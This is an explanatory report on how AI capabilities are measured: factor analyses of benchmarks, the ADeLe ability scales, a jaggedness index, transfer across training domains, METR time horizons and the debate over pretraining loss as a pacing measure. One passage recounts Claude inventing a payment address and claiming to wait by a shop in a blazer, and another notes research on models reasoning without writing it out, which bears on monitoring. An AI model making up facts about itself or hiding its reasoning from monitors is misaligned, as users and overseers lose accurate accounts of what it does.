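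Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors using two rules of thumb. They kept factors that accounted for more variance than a single task does, and they aimed to account for 85% of the variance in total. Krakauer mentions a standard objection to the first rule, which is that it keeps too many factors in small samples. Some of the eight do look weak. The strongest loading on the social and ethical factor is 0.38, so the factor accounts for only 14% (0.38²) of the variation in the task most closely tied to it.

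The factors were fairly stable, though. Leaving out 30% of the models turned the axes by less than 14 degrees, although refitting with six or seven factors turned them by 43 to 60 degrees. Maimon and colleagues could also run a new model on 12 tasks and use the factors to reconstruct its scores on all 44, which worked acceptably for 19 of the 20 models they tried. They describe eight factors as a workable level of detail for their set of tasks and do not claim it is the one correct number.

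A four-axis extension of the ECI, dating from August 2026, includes people as well as AI systems. It treats groups of humans, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and the predicted score on a benchmark rises with:

w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d

The weights w reflect how much the benchmark draws on each ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the terms are summed, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The four axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests.

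The scores alone could not determine these axes. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, so the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. Requiring human experts to be at least as good as ordinary people at everything did not resolve the disagreement. The runs agreed on the axes only under the further assumption that each release in a family of models tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently, and runs of a version with three axes disagreed again.

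Four axes predict much better than one. On scores left out of the calculation, the final four-axis version beat a single axis by about 1,000 points, give or take 33. It beat a four-axis version without the extra assumptions by only about 107, so most of the gain comes from the additional axes. Some of the gain probably comes from including people, who find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard. Many models show the reverse, so no single axis can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test. The axis for older question-answering tests is partly an artifact of which models were tested, because nobody has run its most typical benchmarks on models newer than mid-2024.

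The analyses so far infer abilities from differences between test-takers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the tasks instead. Its system, ADeLe, uses 18 scales written in advance. Eleven describe general abilities such as logical reasoning, five describe areas of knowledge, and two describe other sources of difficulty (how unusual a task is and how much work it involves).

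Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above, with a written description of every level. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is away. Working out where she will look for it might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. An AI model rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, giving 289,944 ratings.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* defines a system's ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2. Unlike a single index, the profile of abilities also shows why the system would fail.

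To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 models. The ADeLe Team reports that these predictors scored 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks they had never seen, using the same measure as the table above. Microsoft gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure is not the share of predictions that were correct, and appears to be the score for familiar tasks.

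These results show that the scales are useful, but not that AI systems have 18 separate abilities. Fifteen models can differ from one another in at most 14 independent directions, so this sample could not have revealed 18. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as researchers then check which ones predict performance.

### Why the counts disagree

| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Number of abilities |
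|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 1 |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 tasks | 3 |
| Four-axis extension of the ECI | Models and groups of people | Benchmarks, including abstract puzzles | 4 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models | 6 benchmarks | 7 |
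| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models | 44 tasks | 8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 models | 63 tasks | 18, chosen in advance |

The disagreement comes partly from differences in the tests. Nobody can find an ability that none of the tests uses, and ten benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding offer less chance of finding separate factors than 44 varied tasks do. The ADeLe Team makes this criticism of Burnham's analysis, which relied mostly on tests of reasoning and mathematics.

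The choice of models matters just as much. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so an ability that every model in the sample has, or that every model lacks, cannot appear as a factor. For example, a factor analysis of airliners would not identify the ability to fly, because all airliners have it. The ADeLe Team gives this as a main reason why studies of successive generations of models have found one, two or three factors. This is also a problem for drawing an envelope, because an ability that all current models lack would have no axis until some model acquired it.

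The number of abilities an analyst finds can depend on the assumed relation between ability and score, even when the models and tests are the same. Kearns analysed 19 tasks from an open leaderboard. When he assumed a straight line, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When he assumed an S-shaped curve, as the ECI does, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, and a third for 14%.

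The curve makes this difference because it stretches the ends of the scale. A score p corresponds to an ability x = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rise from 50% to 59% counts as 0.36, while a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.40. A straight line treats the two rises as equal. Kearns also tried adding each model's size, but this hardly changed the shares once the curve was in use.

Two descriptions can agree on every score and still seem to disagree about what the abilities are. Suppose a model scores 60% in mathematics and 40% in coding, so its average is 50% and the difference is 20 points. Someone could use the two scores to describe separate abilities in mathematics and coding, or use the average and difference to describe general ability plus a tendency to specialise. Both descriptions use two numbers and contain the same information. Factor analysts have the same freedom to rotate their axes,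 and they usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret.

We have no method comparable to the dimensional analysis of lift for determining the number of AI abilities in advance. A practical alternative is to keep as many axes as improve prediction, but that number varies. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance and that up to three were larger than chance would produce. It used three for its main predictions, but in some cases two, or more than three, worked better.

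### One ability or many

Counting the axes does little to explain why scores rise together. Burnham describes two worlds that could produce the same benchmark table. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all that work.

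AI has sometimes resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. One could test this by checking whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

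Krakauer recounts that psychologists have argued about a similar question for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single hidden variable, general intelligence, to explain this. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that no such variable was necessary. If each test draws on many small components, and different tests share some of them, the scores will correlate anyway.

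Correlations between benchmarks cannot settle the dispute, because scores can correlate even when the underlying skills are unrelated. Suppose that every model has 100 small, uncorrelated skills, each with a variance of 1, and that each benchmark score is the sum of 70 skills picked at random. Two benchmarks will share 70 × 70 / 100 = 49 skills on average. Each score then has a variance of 70 and their covariance is 49, so the correlation is 49 / 70 = 0.7.

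Every pair of benchmarks in the earlier example of five invented models had this same correlation, which a single general factor with a loading of 0.84 also explained perfectly. Someone who saw only the correlations could not tell whether the models had one ability or a hundred.

The explanations have different implications for training. In the deep world, any training that improves a model on one benchmark should improve it on all of them, while in the purest contingent world it should improve the model only on that benchmark. In Thomson's account, the result depends on which small skills the training changes. If it improves all 70 skills behind the first benchmark equally, a second benchmark that shares 49 of them gets 70% of the gain. If it improves only the other 21, the second benchmark gains nothing, even though the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7 across models.

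Comparisons between existing models suggest that developers can raise some abilities separately. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models had much higher general ability and were also better at the knowledge tested by the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Size made almost no difference to the extra ability in following instructions, which depended on how developers had trained the models after pretraining. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on size, while training models to reason at length improved logic, abstraction and the understanding of other people. These are only associations, because models that differ in size or training also differ in other ways.

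### Training on one domain and testing on another

Experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can train a model on one kind of task and test it on others. Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Researchers mainly use tasks such as maths problems and puzzles, because a program can check the answers.

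Training on one kind of task can improve performance on others. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on games made little progress at the games but improved by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% in a group of cognitive tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark whether it was trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved performance in mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

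These gains would be surprising if every ability needed its own training. But some of them may come from formatting. A model can fail a benchmark because its answers are not in the form the grader expects, and training on almost anything with a similar format could fix that. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested it on ordinary maths problems. Its score rose from 13% to 65% on one benchmark, but only from 83% to 88% on another, where the original model already formatted its answers correctly. The smaller gain is better evidence of improved reasoning, although it is transfer from one kind of mathematics to another. Training the model only to imitate worked examples gave no improvement on the second benchmark.

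Other abilities moved less, and some got worse. In *When Domains Interact*, training in other domains helped somewhat with science, but logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. *Where and What to Reward?* found that training on chat helped mathematics more than training on mathematics helped chat. Models improved at open-ended requests only when a second model scored their replies, and when a program checked their answers, the gains soon levelled off.

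In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9% to 24% with one set of training problems and to 21% with another, but it made the model worse at coding. The puzzle gains conflict with the results of *When Domains Interact*, so transfer may depend on the starting model and the particular tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) similarly found that, of more than 20 open models strong at mathematics, only some had also improved in other domains.

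Thomson's overlapping components fit the findings that practice in mathematics can harm coding and that practice in conversation can help mathematics. The first finding is hard to explain with a single underlying ability, and the second cannot be explained if abilities are fully separate. The evidence on this later stage of training is somewhat closer to the contingent world of the two Burnham describes, because the gains outside the trained domain are patchy and a developer cannot count on them.

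Pretraining looks more like the deep world. It had exposed the 4-billion-parameter model to a lot of mathematics before the experiment. Almost any further training then raised the model's maths score by a similar amount, which suggests that this training brought out an ability the model already had. Learning to predict a huge and varied collection of text probably builds many abilities at once, including the components that different tasks share.

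Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they may underestimate how well skills transfer in the largest systems. Developers' choices give only indirect evidence about those systems. Burnham notes that developers invest heavily in training tasks for particular industries, which would make little sense if one ability governed everything, though he adds that such training might still transfer well. If much of the work of improving each ability is separate, the strong first component partly reflects developers' decision to improve many abilities together.

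## How uneven are the abilities of AI systems?

A single number can rank AI systems well but still be a poor guide to which tasks a particular system will fail. Models that could answer doctoral-level science questions have failed at things most people find easy. Researchers call AI abilities "jagged" because they are uneven compared with the usual human profile. This jaggedness matters when estimating a capability envelope because testers can try only a small sample of tasks and have to infer how a system would perform on the rest.

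### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which describes a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and guidance on how to prompt it.

GPT-4 could do one group of 18 tasks well. In these tasks, the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market by proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing marketing copy. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

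Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose another task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. A separate group of consultants had to advise a company about its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed what the figures meant. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who didn't.

Both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting work, so neither group had much warning of whether the model would help or mislead them. The 19-point loss measures how people performed with the model, so it depends on how readily they accepted its answers. It also comes from a single task, chosen because the model would fail it, so it doesn't show how common such tasks were. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the figures are out of date. The study's lasting finding is that skilled professionals can misjudge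 the limits of a model's abilities, and can do worse with the model than without it.

### A jaggedness index

In January 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a way to put a number on this unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first convert a model's score on each task into human standard deviations:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

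Here x_i is the model's score on task i, μ_i is the average human score, and σ_i is the standard deviation of the human scores. They then cap each z at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people at every task. A model can therefore score 0 whether it is very bad or very good at all of them.

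Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. One is AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
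| z for maths | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z for visual puzzles | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better at maths and much better at the puzzles, so the distance shrank and the index fell to 0.91.

Morris and colleagues offer this only to illustrate the method, and it is very weak evidence that Google's models are becoming smoother. Part of the fall comes from the tests' maximum scores. Full marks on AIME would give a z of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had room to gain only 0.51 in maths, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. Almost any large improvement would have narrowed the gap between the two scores. A model with full marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because human scores on the two tests have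 different averages and spreads.

The choice of tasks matters even more. If someone added eight more maths tests to the list and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z of 1.99 on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90 without any change to the model. That is almost exactly the drop that Google achieved with a new model. Morris and colleagues suggest drawing up the list from theories of human cognition, from practical skills or from the work that people give to AI. Each has drawbacks. Theories of cognition give a manageable ten to twenty categories but may miss skills that people lack, while one European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries.

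The comparison group also affects the result. The maths baseline in the example comes from people with mathematical expertise. Ordinary adults would score far lower on AIME, so the model's peak in maths would look much higher relative to their scores.

### Old weaknesses and current ones

Lists of things that AI cannot do go out of date quickly. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner recalled that a year earlier the best models could answer about half the questions in a test of doctoral-level science, but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' experiment, still counted simple visual puzzles as a weakness in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, late 2025). Yet Gemini 3 Pro's 75% on ARC-AGI-1 already beat the human average, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3,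 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mathematics was another notorious weakness until developers concentrated on it. Image generators were also notoriously bad at producing readable text, a problem Mollick considered largely solved when Google released Nano Banana Pro.

Some well-known failures come from 2025, when Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office. Toner recounts that Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss and gave customers a payment address it had made up. It also told someone it was waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. These failures involved one model in one setup, so we can't tell from them whether the models of late 2026 would do the same.

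OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

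The difference of 54 points is large, but it isn't proof of jaggedness in the sense of Morris and colleagues. People may also find the coding much harder than the monitoring, in which case the agents would have a fairly human profile. EconoTimes also gives success rates for assignments grouped by how long a person would need:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
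| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose by about the same number of points. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

These rates are lower than benchmark results suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated time horizons from ECI scores and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's data for the same models.

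Those ratios are uncertain because Naam's benchmark figures are converted from another scale. He also discusses the objection that some real assignments may be impossible. If more than a fifth of a company's assignments were impossible, no system could reach an 80% success rate on them, however short the tasks. Still, the direction of the gap is credible, because OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

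METR has added more open-ended work to its tests in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff thought none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations were useful.

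The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a model can clear the bar without being really useful. Either way, models are improving at designing evaluations but remain weaker at it than at coding.

### How uneven models can fit on one axis

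Models can be this uneven and still show a strong general factor in benchmark scores, with a single number predicting their results well, because the two findings rest on different comparisons. Factor analysis subtracts each test's average and then compares models with one another. The jaggedness index compares a model with people across its whole profile.

Here are three invented models, with their scores in human standard deviations:

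| Model | Maths | Coding | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | +1 | −1 | −3 | 1.63 |
| G | +2 | 0 | −2 | 1.63 |
| H | +3 | +1 | −1 | 1.63 |
| Average of the three | +2 | 0 | −2 | |

Every model here is a little more jagged than Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the two-task example. All three are much better at maths than at visual puzzles. But subtracting the bottom row removes that pattern and leaves −1 for model F, 0 for G and +1 for H on every test. All the correlations are 1, and the first principal component accounts for 100% of the variance.

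A group of smooth models can still have a weak general factor. For example, four models could each be 0.1 standard deviations above or below the human average in maths, and likewise in coding, with one model for each combination. None has a jaggedness index above 0.1, so all four are very smooth. Yet the two abilities are uncorrelated, and the first component accounts for only half the variance. The jaggedness of a group of models therefore can't be worked out from the strength of its general factor, or vice versa.

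The Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for strengths and weaknesses that all models share through its estimates of benchmark difficulty. If visual puzzles are easy for people but hard for every model, the index assigns the puzzles a high difficulty, and the models can still fit well on a single capability scale. The calculation includes no human scores, so it can't show that people find the puzzles easy. The four-axis extension of the index includes people among the test-takers, and it needed extra axes partly to account for such differences between people and models.

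Real models also have some strengths and weaknesses of their own, such as the Claude models' relative strength in agentic work, and these weaken the general factor. Weaknesses that models share don't weaken it, but they surprise users whichever model they choose.

A model's position on a single capability axis helps predict its score on a benchmark whose difficulty for models is already known. For a new kind of task, researchers must first measure that difficulty, and they may misjudge it if they rely on how hard people find the task.

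### Will the gaps fill?

Toner expects AI to stay uneven for some time, mainly because some work is much easier to check than other work. Reinforcement learning suits maths and coding, where a program can check the answers, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good. Planning a child's summer, with its overlapping camps, reviews and friends' plans, is not very demanding intellectually, but it also has no obvious score to train on.

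Recent progress gives some support for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Toner's other reasons have more to do with where people use AI. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants relies on awkward university portals, partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to call for an exception. Military users, unlike scientists in a laboratory, also face enemies who have reason to trick the AI. Physical work is another obstacle, even in jobs that seem purely mental. Toner doubts that a system without hands-on experience could advise on a troublesome experiment as well as a scientist with 40 or 50 years in the lab.

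These obstacles could make AI's usefulness uneven even if its abilities were quite even. For example, a model that reads documents perfectly still can't use a rule that nobody wrote down. Some of the unevenness in an envelope therefore comes from the combination of model and setting, and a test of the model alone won't measure it.

Mollick adds that language models in late 2025 could not permanently learn a new task from doing it, and he thought this might prove harder to fix than researchers expected. He also argues that a small weakness can keep an AI system from finishing a large job alone. In one study he describes, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve medical reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about twelve work-years. It screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers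 for unpublished data. Although these limits caused less than 1% of the errors, the process still needed a person to handle the files and emails.

Something similar may be happening at OpenAI. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Grendel1209 (2026) noted from the company's charts that researchers' use of coding agents had grown by about 900% since July and that lines of code per person had risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power could explain the levelling-off just as well as a weakness in the agents. Some of Mollick's own examples have nothing to do with ability, such as clinical trials, which take time however quickly AI finds new drugs.

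Toner describes several versions of the opposing view. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a person can do remotely. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. She considers a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, the clearest example. It places GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-school student, and extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A chart like this cannot represent a system that performs like a researcher in some respects and like a preschooler in others.

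Tomas Pueyo, whose picture of the frontier Mollick reproduces, argues instead that AI can stay relatively bad at some things and still overtake people at all of them, because human ability is more or less fixed and AI keeps improving. If the invented model G improved by three standard deviations on every test, it would score +5, +3 and +1. It would then beat the average person on all three tests, but its abilities would be as uneven as before.

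The jaggedness index would be misleading in that case. With a cap of 3, the values become 3, 3 and 1, and the index falls from 1.63 to 0.94, although the gaps between the model's abilities have not shrunk. Anyone using the index to settle this dispute should therefore report the uncapped scores too.

These views lead to different expectations. If gaps fill because models become more general, performance on tasks that nobody trained for should catch up with maths and coding. If Toner is right, the gap in performance between checkable and uncheckable work should persist for years, and the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal. She does not deny that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. Mollick expects sudden jumps in ability when developers find and fix the weakness holding a system back, after which further weaknesses will be discovered. Pueyo's view implies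 that relative weaknesses can remain but will stop mattering to users.

So far, the record fits Mollick's account best. AI systems were once weak at visual puzzles, mathematics and text in images, but they became strong or nearly so at each once developers worked on it, and discussion moved to other weaknesses. The improvement in designing evaluations is some evidence that gaps fill more generally, since no program can easily score that work. Automated research might speed this up, but it would also face Toner's problem, because an automated researcher needs a way to tell whether it has fixed a weakness. The tasks that would decide the question are the hardest to measure, and according to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

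### Guessing at untested tasks

Assuming that results change smoothly between tested points requires a way to order those points. This is simple for a wing's angle, because 6 degrees lies between 4 and 8. Tasks are usually ordered by how long they take a person, but this works only roughly.

METR's original method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so tasks of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours should be equally spaced in difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The 30-minute task is therefore almost as easy for AI as the 3-minute one, and a tester who tried only the 3-minute and 5-hour tasks would underestimate how well a system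 does on the 30-minute task.

That kind of error is easy to fix, because a tester can replace the straight line with a smooth curve. Unevenness between kinds of task is harder to fix. An AI agent may be much more likely to succeed at one task than at another even though each takes a person three hours, and no change to the time scale will separate the two. The consultants in 2023 faced a similar problem, because the brand analysis did not look unsuitable for GPT-4, and some who used the model for it accepted a wrong answer.

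A better set of scales might make the frontier look less jagged. Predictors based on ADeLe's 18 scales of task demands did fairly well even on unfamiliar tasks, so some performance that looks erratic when tasks are ranked by how hard people find them must follow a pattern. But those predictions were right only on average, and a safety case has to account for the exceptions, especially when a system is unexpectedly good at something dangerous.

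Success on long tasks can also change abruptly even when each component improves steadily. Suppose a job has five independent steps, and a system succeeds at four of them 99% of the time and at the fifth 10% of the time. It will complete the whole job 0.99⁴ × 0.10, or about 10%, of the time. If developers raise the weak step to 95%, the success rate jumps to about 91%. Perfecting the other four steps instead would leave it at about 10%. A tester who measured only the finished job would see the original system fail about 90% of the time and could not tell that improving one step would make it usually succeed.

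## Does fixing one measured quantity fix what a system can do?

The weak step in that example is a hidden variable, a quantity that changes the outcome but is not one of the envelope's axes. For pilots, the classic hidden variable is ice. A thin, rough layer on a wing disturbs the air enough to cause a stall at a lower angle of attack than expected, and neither the airspeed indicator nor the altimeter shows the ice.

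On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 airliner was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. Rubber strips along the front of its wings could inflate to crack off ice, but freezing drizzle had built up a ridge of ice behind them. When the crew retracted the flaps, the angle of attack rose. At only about 5 degrees, the airflow separated from the wing near the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, and forced them to full deflection. All 68 people on board died. With the flaps up, the aircraft's speed, altitude and load factor had been well inside its normal limits. The aircraft had been designed to meet icing rules that covered only smaller drops. US regulators did not extend those rules to freezing drizzle until 2014, and then only for certain new designs.

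In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use one number, pretraining loss, to track the general intelligence of their models, and agree on common limits based partly on it. Anthropic replied with figures of its own. The exchange is an unusually direct test of whether two models that match on one measured quantity must be equally capable.

### What pretraining loss measures

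A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in these predictions, before any later training:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

N is the number of tokens, p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

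*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss and perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives a probability of 20% to "really", 50% to "like" and 10% to "chocolate" as it reaches each of them. The negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, about 1.5, and the perplexity is about 4.6. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

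The test text has to be new to the model, because a model can predict a memorised passage without having learned anything more general. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards it has used internal code that it keeps out of training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, records their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

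The first column of figures below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two are derived from it. The last column is the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
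| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

These differences look small for such a large change in ability, partly because loss is an average over every token, including easy ones such as closing brackets. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on working out what a program does. A model that raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 50% has improved a lot, but its loss falls by only 0.01 × (4.61 − 0.69), or 0.04. That is half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another model could lower its loss by the same amount by getting slightly better at predicting how programmers lay out their code.

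### Pachocki's argument for loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because an ideal code stores a token of probability p in −log₂ p bits. A loss of 0.99 therefore corresponds to 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10. To compress text further, a model needs to find regularities in the things the text describes, such as how a program behaves. Pachocki therefore considers progress in compression the main source of surprising new abilities.

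Loss has also held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

Pretraining loss also predicts at least one kind of ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can, after further training, do more without writing out their reasoning. Loss may therefore be a good measure of such unwritten reasoning. But the strongest recent models do much of their work by reasoning in writing, and OpenAI has said, according to overfeed.news, that this does not lower perplexity.

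Even where loss and ability move together, people have learned which abilities come with which loss only after building the model. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities between losses of 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him adding that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A pilot, by contrast, can use a V–n diagram to find out what will happen at a speed they have never flown.

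*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, summarises four difficulties that Pachocki himself lists. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they are far removed from evaluations that anyone could act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The third difficulty bears most directly on the number of axes, because it means that something the loss doesn't measure also changes what a model can do.

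### Models with the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focuses on that omission in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later.

His most telling evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Anthropic scores them on an internal capability index whose values are close to those of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

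| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o's | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

The Rupture Brief gives the loss of 0.904, and Lorica reports the match between GPT-4o and o3. The comparison with GPT-4.5 comes from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix.

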